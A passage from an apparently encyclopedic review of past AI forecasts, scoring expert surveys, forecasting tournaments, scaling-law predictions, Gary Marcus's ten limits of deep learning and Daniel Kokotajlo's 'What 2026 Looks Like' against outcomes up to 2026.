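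As a ten-year forecast of job losses, the 47% would have failed badly. American payroll employment rose from about 136 million in 2013 to about 158 million in 2024. The number of heavy-truck drivers, whose job had an estimated 79% chance of being automatable, rose from about 1.6 million to 2 million in the decade to 2023. The number of accountants, at 94%, rose from about 1.2 million to 1.4 million. The number of telemarketers, at 99%, fell by more than half, but automatic calls, call blocking and online selling probably explain more of that drop than machine learning does. These totals rule out the collapse that many readers of the headlines expected, but they don't show that automation had no effect, because a growing economy can add jobs while machines remove others.

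The nine requirements are a better test of how well Frey and Osborne understood machines. They were right that dexterity would hold computers back, as the state of household robots shows, but creativity was a much weaker barrier than they thought. Their model gave writers and software developers each about a 4% chance of being automatable. Within ten years, programs not trained specifically for either job were producing usable prose and code.

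## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments, 2012–2019

Nearly all earlier forecasts came from people who chose to make them in public. From 2012, researchers asked hundreds of AI specialists the same questions and had them answer with probabilities, which anyone can score.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when they expected "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI.

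| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| People at two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited living AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

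The overall median of 2040 became famous, and Tim Urban used it in his essay. But it depends heavily on the AGI group, who supplied 42% of the replies and had built their careers on the idea that general intelligence was worth pursuing directly. Without them, the median would be between 2048 and 2050. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, complained that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. The invitations also carried the names of the two philosophers, who had organised or hosted the conferences from which most of the replies came.

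Answers could vary greatly between audiences. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most, and respondents could choose more than one. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of neural networks with 40%, faster hardware with 37% and large datasets with 36%. Three in five respondents did not choose neural networks, even though the Toronto network had just won the ImageNet contest. None of the most cited researchers chose brain emulation, compared with 46% of the AGI group.

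The respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, and it had not arrived by then. This is very weak evidence against their forecast, since events with a 10% chance usually don't happen.

### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, dealt with the selection problem by inviting everyone who published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 replied. The invitation didn't mention the survey's subject, so researchers with strong opinions about the future of AI had no special reason to accept.

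Their definition of HLMI was much harder to meet than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. Respondents thought a fast intelligence explosion unlikely, giving a median 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of HLMI.

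Researchers' forecasts differed little by seniority or number of citations, which suggests that expertise wasn't driving the dates. They differed much more by where researchers had studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. Differences in what students learn about AI in the two regions seem unlikely to justify a 44-year gap.

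### How the wording moved the date

Grace and her colleagues asked about each date in two ways. Some respondents gave a year for a stated probability ("When will there be a 50% chance?"), while others gave a probability for a stated year ("How likely is it within 40 years?"). The answers were inconsistent. The median answer to the first question was 40 years, but the median answer to the second was 30%, when consistent answers would have given about 50%. Similarly, for a song good enough for the American Top 40, respondents asked for a year gave an even chance in ten years, while those asked for the probability within ten years gave 27.5%. Asking for the probability by a stated year usually produced later forecasts. Nobody knew which wording was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

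Asking about jobs instead of tasks had a much larger effect. When the researchers asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the combined answer was 122 years, compared with 45 for every task. This makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. Respondents with North American first degrees expected the automation of AI research to take about 124 years, fifty years longer than people from the same region expected it to take for machines to do everything.

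The arithmetic is a further source of error. Each respondent gave three points, such as 10% by 2025, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Analysts draw a smooth curve through each set of points and then combine hundreds of curves into one. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and the choice of method can move the result by several years. One of the survey's narrower questions was about a program that would beat professional testers at all Atari games. Grace and her colleagues averaged the probabilities from both wordings and reported an even chance by about 2025. The median answer to the first wording alone was 2026. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reanalysed the 2016 answers by taking the median of the curves' parameters and got late 2033.

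Press coverage in 2017 gave readers a single year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), without showing how easily the estimate changed depending on how the question was asked. A fair summary would have been that HLMI would probably arrive this century or next, and that the respondents hadn't thought about it much.

### Levermore's scoring

The most useful part of the 2016 survey was a list of 32 narrower milestones, many of them only a few years away. Respondents had estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year if it wanted to. Patrick Levermore (2023) checked the milestones in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. To allow for that year of work, he compared what had appeared in public by then with what respondents had expected to be feasible after five and a half years.

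He judged that ten of the 32 milestones had been met. He added up rough probabilities for all 32 and estimated that the experts had expected about nine, so they were very close on the total.

For the Brier score (the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes), Levermore used only the answers to the first wording and rounded down. For example, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python programs within three years and a 50% chance within ten. That implies a chance of perhaps 20% or 25% within five and a half years, but Levermore counted it as 10%. He also raised any probability below 10% to 10%. His table gives the following sums.

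| Probability used | Milestones | Met by 2023 | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |

The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Giving every milestone the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22. The experts were good at estimating how many milestones would be reached but only slightly useful on which ones, though the rounding probably hides some of their skill.

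Levermore then shifted all the dates to test whether the experts had been too cautious or too bold. The score worsened to 0.27 (he also gives 0.26) when every milestone took 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 when every milestone arrived 1.5 times sooner. Both changes look too large, since recalculating from his table with the rounding he describes gives 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones. The experts' own dates still score best, but by a smaller margin.

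The score also depends on individual judgements. Levermore decided that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks, but Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, published later in 2023, counts that milestone as met. Levermore also marked the Atari milestone as unmet, whereas Zhang and colleagues count DeepMind's Agent57 as meeting it. Changing both verdicts would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% throughout. Both changes would make the experts' forecasts look too slow, so the disagreement is about whether the experts were well calibrated or too cautious.

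Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, but more slowly than they expected at games and robotics.

### The milestones in 2026

In Levermore's table, 28 of the 32 milestones have a 50% date ten years away or less, so those dates had passed by the middle of 2026. Fifteen are exactly ten years away, which suggests that many respondents chose a round number. If both wordings of the question are counted, as in the original paper, only 20 milestones have a 50% date within ten years.

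The verdicts below are this reference's own. They rely on the full descriptions that respondents saw, which are often stricter than the short labels.

| Milestone | 50% date | Position in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | Language models have done this since about 2021 | Met early |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2023 | Language models have done this since 2023 | Met on time |
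| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | The best systems do this for most widely used languages | Met, about on time |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 2026 | AI-made songs have reached specialist sales charts | Disputed |
| Compose a song that experienced listeners take for a new one by a particular star | 2026 | Imitations fool many ordinary listeners | Disputed |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | Agent57 passed the benchmark on 57 games in 2020 | Probably met early |
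| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2021 | AlphaStar fell short in 2019, and no later program has clearly done it | Not met in public |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021 | Robots fold clothes in demonstrations, but slowly | Not met |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | 2026 | Robots build small models | Not met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | AI systems did this in 2025 | Met about 25 years early |

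AI's clearest success was on the Python milestone, where experts underestimated progress in one of their most obvious errors. Respondents in 2016 were imagining a program that could write a routine to sort a list, given a description of a sorted list and a few examples. By 2026, language models were writing whole applications.

The essay milestone requires the essay to "pass plagiarism detectors". In 2016 these detectors looked for copied passages, and language models rarely copy an essay word for word. Schools now also use detectors that try to recognise AI writing, but a respondent in 2016 could hardly have meant those, so the milestone counts as met.

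The song milestones are harder to judge. In November 2025 a track credited to an AI act called Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads, but a song can top that chart with a few thousand sales, far fewer than a Top 40 hit needs. The streaming company Deezer reported the same month that 97% of 9,000 people could not tell which of three tracks were made by AI. That is strong evidence about ordinary listeners, but the milestone for imitating a star specifies experienced listeners, who know what a Taylor Swift album sounds like.

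The StarCraft forecast is hard to score because it was about when the milestone would be "feasible". DeepMind moved on to other work after AlphaStar, but with 2026 hardware and another year's effort, a large laboratory could very likely have beaten the best professionals. If so, the experts were right, though there is no match to prove it. Zhang and colleagues recognized this problem and asked in their own survey when a milestone would be achieved and made public.

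That explanation doesn't work for the laundry forecast, because companies have spent heavily on household robots and a machine that folded clothes as fast as a shop employee would be worth a lot of money. Respondents gave such a machine a 50% chance of arriving within five and a half years and a 90% chance within ten. They expected it decades before a machine that could match the best Putnam contestants.

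The Putnam competition is a yearly mathematics examination for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and its median score is often close to zero. In 2016, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of success by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90. Those problems were already public, so the model may have seen solutions. The start-up Axiom then reported computer-checkable proofs of all twelve problems from the December 2025 competition, though some took longer than the time contestants were allowed. Even if the 2016 forecast is taken to require identical conditions, that would delay the milestone by only a year or two.

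The experts' most confident forecasts are a fairer test than these selected cases. Respondents gave nine milestones at least a 90% chance of being met within ten years, so good calibration would mean that about eight were. Levermore counted four as already met by 2023, namely grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists, answering simple factual questions and winning at poker. The laundry milestone was missed, and apparently so was the video game Angry Birds, which respondents had expected AI to master before almost anything else. The other three are arguable, and they are StarCraft, telephone banking and beating novices at half of all Atari games after twenty minutes of practice.

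Levermore's calculation can be repeated for 2026. His rounding puts 19 milestones at 50%, so each adds 0.25 to the total regardless of the outcome. The rest of the score comes from the nine confident forecasts and the four distant ones, with each distant one counted as 10%. If Putnam is the only distant milestone met, the score is 0.23 if all three arguable cases are decided in the experts' favor and 0.30 if none is. Meeting one more distant milestone would add 0.025. The most likely is proving publishable theorems, which respondents put fifty years away, because language models have already found some new proofs.

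This result is provisional because Levermore's extra year would give some tasks until mid-2027 to appear. Still, the experts did no better, or only slightly better, than a person who answered 50% to everything, and their good score in 2023 was partly luck in when the forecasts were marked. The total stayed so accurate because their errors went in both directions. That accuracy would have been very little help to someone using the survey to decide whether to train as a programmer or a warehouse worker.

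### The Metaculus tournament

Researchers who build AI systems may have no particular skill at forecasting, so people who forecast as a hobby were a natural alternative. Metaculus is a website where users predict events and earn points for accuracy. Its combined forecast gives more weight to users with good records. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, using the combined forecast at the moment each question closed.

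Forecasters predicted numbers, such as the market value of technology companies or the best score on an image recognition test, by giving a range with a probability for each part of it. Prieto tested for bias by finding where the true value fell within each range. Over the whole tournament, the true values fell about where they should if the forecasters were unbiased, with about as many in the upper half as in the lower half and about a tenth in the top tenth.

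The categories looked quite different, however.

| Category | Direction of the error |
|---|---|
| Scores on standard tests of AI systems ("benchmarks") | Forecasters expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Too much |
| Number of research papers | Too much |
| Economic indicators | Slightly too much, but possibly chance |

Prieto is rightly cautious about concluding that AI improved faster than expected but attracted less attention than expected. One of the computing questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers used mostly for scientific simulations rather than AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. The benchmark result is more reliable, and it agrees with Levermore's finding on text and code.

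The forecasters were not very accurate. About 70% of the combined forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers, which is a low standard. Metaculus gives that even spread a score of zero, and higher scores are better. The AI questions averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site, though the AI questions may have been harder. Having more forecasters didn't improve accuracy. Forecasts were no less accurate on longer-term questions, but the longest ran only a few years. When the forecasters expected too much, they were usually wrong by a lot, with the true value falling in the bottom tenth of their range more often than in the next four-tenths.

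Forecasts were better on an earlier, smaller set of Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020. Top forecasters and AI safety specialists answered these questions, averaging 1.77 on the eleven that asked for a number. Eleven questions are too few to show that choosing the forecasters carefully improved the results.

Even a good record on such questions would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting HLMI, because two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will be able to do everything. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on questions about 2025.

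### How the date for HLMI moved

The surveys' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI are all still in the future, so nobody can score the forecasts directly. But comparing successive surveys shows whether later groups of experts gave similar dates.

| Survey | Respondents analysed | Year for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
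| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The 2019 figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used an easier definition, under which machines had only to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. This should have produced an earlier date, so the match with 2016 suggests that opinion had, if anything, moved later. They also asked 49 of the 2016 respondents again, using the original definition. The group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be due to chance.

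The other three come from repeats of the 2016 survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the thirteen-year drop between 2022 and 2023. They had expanded from two conferences to six publication venues, but this doesn't seem to explain the drop. Question wording still mattered a great deal. Respondents who named a year for a 50% chance put HLMI 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Even the 34-year figure was shorter than the combined figure from a year earlier, so the change in opinion was real. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports the latest survey. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in it, because those companies now publish less.

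Repeated revision in one direction suggests that the earlier forecasts were flawed. A forecaster who says 2060 but suspects she will say 2047 next year should move her date now. When forecasts take proper account of the evidence, it is hard to guess which way the next revision will go. A careful forecaster could still move her date earlier twice in a row after two surprises, and ChatGPT did surprise most people.

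But the 2022 answers were poor even given what AI could already do that summer. Alexander looked at the forecasts for milestones that AI had already met. Respondents expected a program to beat professional poker players in 2027, though Pluribus had done so in 2019. They expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2025, four years after language models could. Respondents also did badly on milestones that were still open. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and, by Alexander's account, met five that they had put four to ten years away. This suggests that their errors didn't arise only because they assumed the questions about milestones already met had some hidden difficulty.

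Alexander suspects that many respondents were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable. Someone who thinks a task is hard but not hopeless would say "about six years" in 2016 and again in 2022. He found that the typical milestone date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. It would have moved six years if respondents had always given the same answer, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. On this explanation, the 2016 respondents' usual answers happened to be nearly right at the time. This accounts for Levermore's result without relying on expertise, and it fits the later scores better.

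Forecasters on Metaculus also changed their predictions of when a program would be able to pass an American college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a Turing test. Alexander records that the crowd's date started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, rose most of the way back, and fell again in the spring of 2022. The second fall followed papers from Google and DeepMind that mostly confirmed what GPT-3 had suggested. Unlike the surveyed researchers, these forecasters reacted before ChatGPT was released.

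Researchers have also recently become more pessimistic about the consequences. The median researcher gave a 5% chance in 2016, and 2% in 2019, that HLMI would turn out extremely badly, such as by causing human extinction. By December 2024, the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, on a slightly different question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. These estimates probably deserve even less weight than the forecast dates, since respondents had no smaller disasters of the same kind to learn from.

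Researchers had much more experience of capable systems when they gave the later HLMI dates than they did in 2016, which is a reason to prefer those dates. But the later forecasts are not much more coherent. In the December 2024 survey, researchers who considered every occupation instead of every task gave a 50% chance of automation by 2098, 56 years after the HLMI date. The gap was 77 years in 2016, and the people who run the surveys still can't fully explain it.

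## Language models arrive, and who had foreseen them, 2015–2022

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, builds on a model trained for a simple task, predicting the next piece of a text. In 2015 few people expected this training to enable a machine to translate, write programs and pass examinations. Several researchers and writers have since gained a reputation for having foreseen it, but their writing from the time supports some of these reputations better than others.

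### Predicting the next word

Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explains next-letter prediction with the word "hello". The network must learn that "e" follows "h", "l" follows "he", another "l" follows "hel", and "o" follows "hell". It gives every possible letter a score, and backpropagation shifts the weights to raise the right letter's score and lower the others. Nobody has to label the text, because the right letter is always the next one in it. Since the first "l" is followed by another "l" and the second by "o", the network has to keep some record of what came before. To write, the trained network picks a likely next letter, adds it to the text and predicts again.

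Today's language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers measure their error by the "loss", the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, and about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary). When a model had plenty of text to learn from, its loss followed

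*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

where *N* is the number of weights. Ten times as many weights therefore multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, whatever the starting size.

| Weights | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10% |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 14% |

This is a small improvement for a tenfold increase, and the next cut of 16% requires another tenfold increase, but the improvement was predictable. A company could train a few small models and estimate the loss of a huge one before paying to train it. It couldn't use the formula to predict what the huge model would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to economic growth, which is smooth in total but doesn't show which particular inventions are behind it.

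Their advice on how to divide extra computing power between model size and text was wrong. For ten times the computing power, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seemed at odds with their own formulas, in which a tenfold increase in text lowers the loss by 20% and a tenfold increase in weights lowers it by 16%. The team reasoned that larger models learn more from each token.

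Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for every tenfold increase in computing power. Kaplan's team had shrunk the training steps on the same schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than necessary. To test the new finding, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used the same computing power but had four times as many weights and about a fifth of the text.

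Kaplan and colleagues also expected their laws to fail at or before a trillion weights and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They wondered whether a model of that size would have learned everything that text can reliably teach. Later models have passed both figures by a wide margin and kept improving, though much of the recent improvement came from training done after the text-prediction stage.

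### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do

OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019 and GPT-3, with 175 billion, in May 2020. Before these models, getting a language system to do a particular task usually meant collecting thousands of labelled examples and training the system on them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes presenting the task in the model's input text instead. For example, a user types a few English phrases with their French translations, then one more English phrase. Without any change to its weights, the model continues with the French translation because that is the most likely next text.

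GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, but it was bad at tasks like these. It correctly answered only 4% of a set of questions people had typed into Google. On a different set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64% right with no examples and 71% with several, better than systems that other researchers had trained specifically to answer such questions from memory. It could do three-digit arithmetic, use an invented word after seeing one definition, and write short news articles that people had trouble telling from real ones. It still struggled to judge whether one statement followed from another.

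### Who foresaw the method

The idea that predicting text takes intelligence is older than these models. In 2006 the AI theorist Marcus Hutter offered a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, and Hutter argued that doing this very well would require knowledge and reasoning. But the rules count the program's size towards the total, so nobody could win with a network of billions of weights, the method that later succeeded at predicting text.

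Karpathy trained one of his 2015 networks on the same Wikipedia text. These networks read one character at a time and were "recurrent", meaning they carried a running memory forward. One trained on Shakespeare produced verse that was laid out correctly but made little sense. Another, with about 10 million weights, was trained on the source code of the Linux operating system. It closed brackets and indented lines correctly but used variables it had never defined. In one network, Karpathy found a unit that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks, though he had not programmed it to do so. Training a network to predict text favors anything that improves its predictions, and GPT-3's abilities came from the same process on a far larger scale.

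He also called "attention", a way for a network to concentrate on the relevant parts of what it has read, the most interesting recent idea in network design. This was excellent judgement about method, as researchers at Google made attention the basis of the transformer two years later. He was less accurate in expecting models that predict single characters to overtake those that predict words, since most models today predict tokens, which are usually words or parts of words.

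Many people now read *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) as a prediction of language models. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that can use increasing computing power had repeatedly beaten programs built on human knowledge, and gave chess, Go, speech recognition and vision as examples. Language models fit this argument in one respect, because their makers give them no rules of grammar. But the essay, which came out a month after GPT-2's announcement, doesn't mention predicting text. Sutton wanted systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", whereas a model trained on the internet contains much of what people have discovered. He also attributed the pattern to the falling price of computing, but prices were falling much too slowly to account for GPT-3, which OpenAI made over a hundred times as large as GPT-2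 within fifteen months by spending far more money.

OpenAI's own researchers have a better claim to having foreseen language models. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. By early 2020 Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to keep improving. Brown and colleagues noted that language models had already grown from 100 million to 17 billion weights, and that each increase had brought gains. They thought it "plausible" that the ability to pick up a task from a few examples would also grow with size, and they then built GPT-3, at great expense, to test this. This was a real, if cautious, forecast about method, made before the result was known.

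In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) was much bolder. He argued that neural networks absorb data and computing power and acquire new abilities as they grow, and that even GPT-3 was trivially small by the world's standards. The essay is dated the day the GPT-3 paper appeared, so he was interpreting a result he already had, and he admitted that the continuing gains had surprised him too. He deserves credit for what he expected to happen after GPT-3, but not for foreseeing GPT-3 itself. His conclusion was still unusual at the time. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he recalled that most readers had scoffed at the GPT-3 paper as an enormous waste for moderate improvements in test scores.

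Others had expected fast progress without expecting this method. Kurzweil predicted that machines would converse by 2029, but he thought engineers would get the software from studying the brain. Shane Legg forecast general intelligence for the late 2020s two decades beforehand, and his company, DeepMind, then became famous for systems that played games. The people who identified text prediction and scale as the route did so only a few years before ChatGPT, when they already had small working models to examine. A reader in 2005 could have found a good guess at the pace of progress but would have struggled to find out which research to fund.

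### Marcus's ten limits

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued in *Deep Learning* (2018) that the field might be "approaching a wall". He listed ten limits of deep learning and thought that general intelligence would require combining it with other techniques, especially the explicit rules of symbolic AI.

He traced many of the limits to a weakness he had demonstrated with small networks in 1997. He trained them to reproduce binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks never learned to switch on their last output. When he fed in 15 (1111), they returned 14 (1110). Adding more units or layers didn't help. He concluded that such networks could fill in gaps between their training examples but couldn't go beyond them.

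Judged by what the leading models did in ordinary use in 2026, the ten limits have fared very differently.

| Limit in 2018 | Position in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data | Training takes far more text than anyone could read, but a trained model can learn a new word from one definition | Half persists |
| Learns shallow patterns that transfer badly | One model translates, programs and explains medical results, though odd changes to a familiar puzzle can mislead it | Mostly gone |
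| Has no natural way to handle nested structure | Models follow long, nested sentences and write deeply nested code | Gone in practice |
| Struggles with inferences that a text leaves unstated | Models explain characters' motives and combine facts from several documents | Mostly gone |
| Is opaque | Researchers can explain only part of what happens inside a large model | Persists |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Models pick up most common sense from text | Mostly gone |
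| Cannot tell causes from correlations | Models handle familiar causes well, and researchers dispute how they do it | Disputed |
| Assumes a stable world | Weights usually stay fixed after training, but models can look up news | Partly persists |
| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | Models still invent facts, and people can still trick them | Persists |
| Is hard to engineer with | Companies sell many products built on models but cannot guarantee their behaviour | Partly persists |

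Language models quickly overcame some of the limits Marcus described. He invented the word "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21, and wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from a definition like this. 28 months later, GPT-3 could use a new word after being given a single definition. Today's models also easily answer his question of whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

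It is harder to tell whether language models have overcome the weakness in the even-number experiment. Given examples in which 2 becomes 2 and 4 becomes 4, a current model will output 15 for 15, but its training data included countless examples of copying. Training on a large share of everything people have written leaves much less outside the training examples, so a correct answer may not show that a model can generalize beyond them. That needn't concern someone who wants help with a tax form, but it matters more to someone who hopes that a model will discover a new kind of physics.

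Most of Marcus's headings include the words "thus far", so they describe the systems of 2018, and they were largely accurate. His views about what to try next are a better test of his foresight, and they were less accurate. He considered training networks to predict the next frame of a video and saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". That method is very close to predicting the next word. He also feared that disappointment over driverless cars, among other things, could cause a sharp fall in funding. Driverless cars did disappoint for several years, but investment in AI still grew enormously.

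Marcus's call for hybrids has held up somewhat better. AI assistants now use calculators, search engines and proof checkers, which follow explicit rules. But the network controls when they are used, and it learned most of the abilities in the table without them. Marcus also proposed some harder tests. Models now pass school science exams easily and can answer open-ended questions about a video, but no robot can assemble whatever tent or flat-pack shelf it is given by following the instructions.

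### Steinhardt's contest

After GPT-3, forecasters could use data to predict whether larger models would improve. OpenAI had tested eight sizes of the model, and *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used those results to project how even larger models would score on various tests. Such projections can miss improvements in training methods, which turned out to matter a great deal.

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest in which "superforecasters", people with very good records on earlier questions, predicted the best scores AI would have a year later on two tests, MMLU and MATH. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from American high-school competitions. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper reviewed the results in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

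| Test | Best score when the contest began | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |

The forecasters had considered anything above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected slower progress than they did. The MMLU result matches Chinchilla's score of 67.5%. Gopher, which used the same computing power with the older training method, had scored about 60%, close to the forecast. So the forecasters were nearly right about what the existing method would achieve but didn't allow for a better one. MATH's creators had warned that larger models alone would not bring much progress. The top-scoring model, Google's Minerva, was very large, but it also had extra training on mathematical text, and it worked through each problem many times and gave its most common answer.

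Steinhardt's next forecast, made in mid-2022, was much more accurate. The July 2023 scores fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, where the 50th would match his central guess exactly. In the 2021 contest, progress was slower than forecast on the question about image classifiers' resistance to deliberately altered pictures, as Marcus would have expected.

Cotra and Piper conclude that most experts were surprised by language models in 2022 and 2023. Some of their evidence is anecdotal. They quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who told the US Senate that he and many others had been surprised. These quotations can't show how common surprise was, because experts who weren't surprised had less to tell reporters or senators.

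In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters both predicted that the most expensive AI training run of 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. In April 2023, Sam Altman said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, published a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". He started from the models of the day and asked at each step what developers would obviously try next. He expected them to turn a text predictor into a chatbot by training it to hold a conversation, and to let it write "notes to self" before answering, a technique researchers now call chain of thought. Then they would have several copies call on one another and check one another's work. He called these groups "bureaucracies", which developers now call agent frameworks.

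Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the story with him.

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| In 2023 chatbot revenue covers training costs of over $100 million | OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion by the end of the year | Right |
| The United States and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | The main American restrictions began in 2022 | Right, but two years too late |
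| In 2024 models stop growing much and the chip shortage eases | Companies trained some larger models and the shortage got worse | Wrong |
| By 2025 developers care more about letting models work for longer than about making them bigger | "Reasoning" models spread from late 2024 | Right |
| In 2025 useful agents emerge from training on games such as Diplomacy | Agents arrived, after training on mathematics, programming and web research | Right on capability and date, wrong on method |
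| By 2026 AI propaganda and censorship have helped to divide Americans into separate internets | The old platforms remain, with some political sorting between them | Wrong |
| The age of the AI assistant arrives in 2026 | Assistants that can carry out long tasks are in wide use | Right |

This record is remarkable because each year's predictions built on those for the year before. Kokotajlo assessed his own predictions, in a conversation with an admiring interviewer, but most of them are easy to check. He says he was rather lucky with the exact years. There is also a selection effect, since interviewers are less likely to interview people whose scenarios went wrong.

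His forecasts about technology were much more accurate than his forecasts about society. Much of the story is about propaganda and censorship. He now thinks he was probably wrong about them, but says the effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed. With that qualification, no result could count against the forecast. For a reader choosing between working on AI agents and working against AI propaganda, the essay would have been far more informative about agents.

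Collier suggested to him that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long physical things take, as he had with chip factories. He answered that he had also forecast that there would be no self-driving cars. That forecast counts against Collier's point because it erred in the other direction, but it was still wrong, since Waymo runs self-driving taxis.

### The expected order of automation

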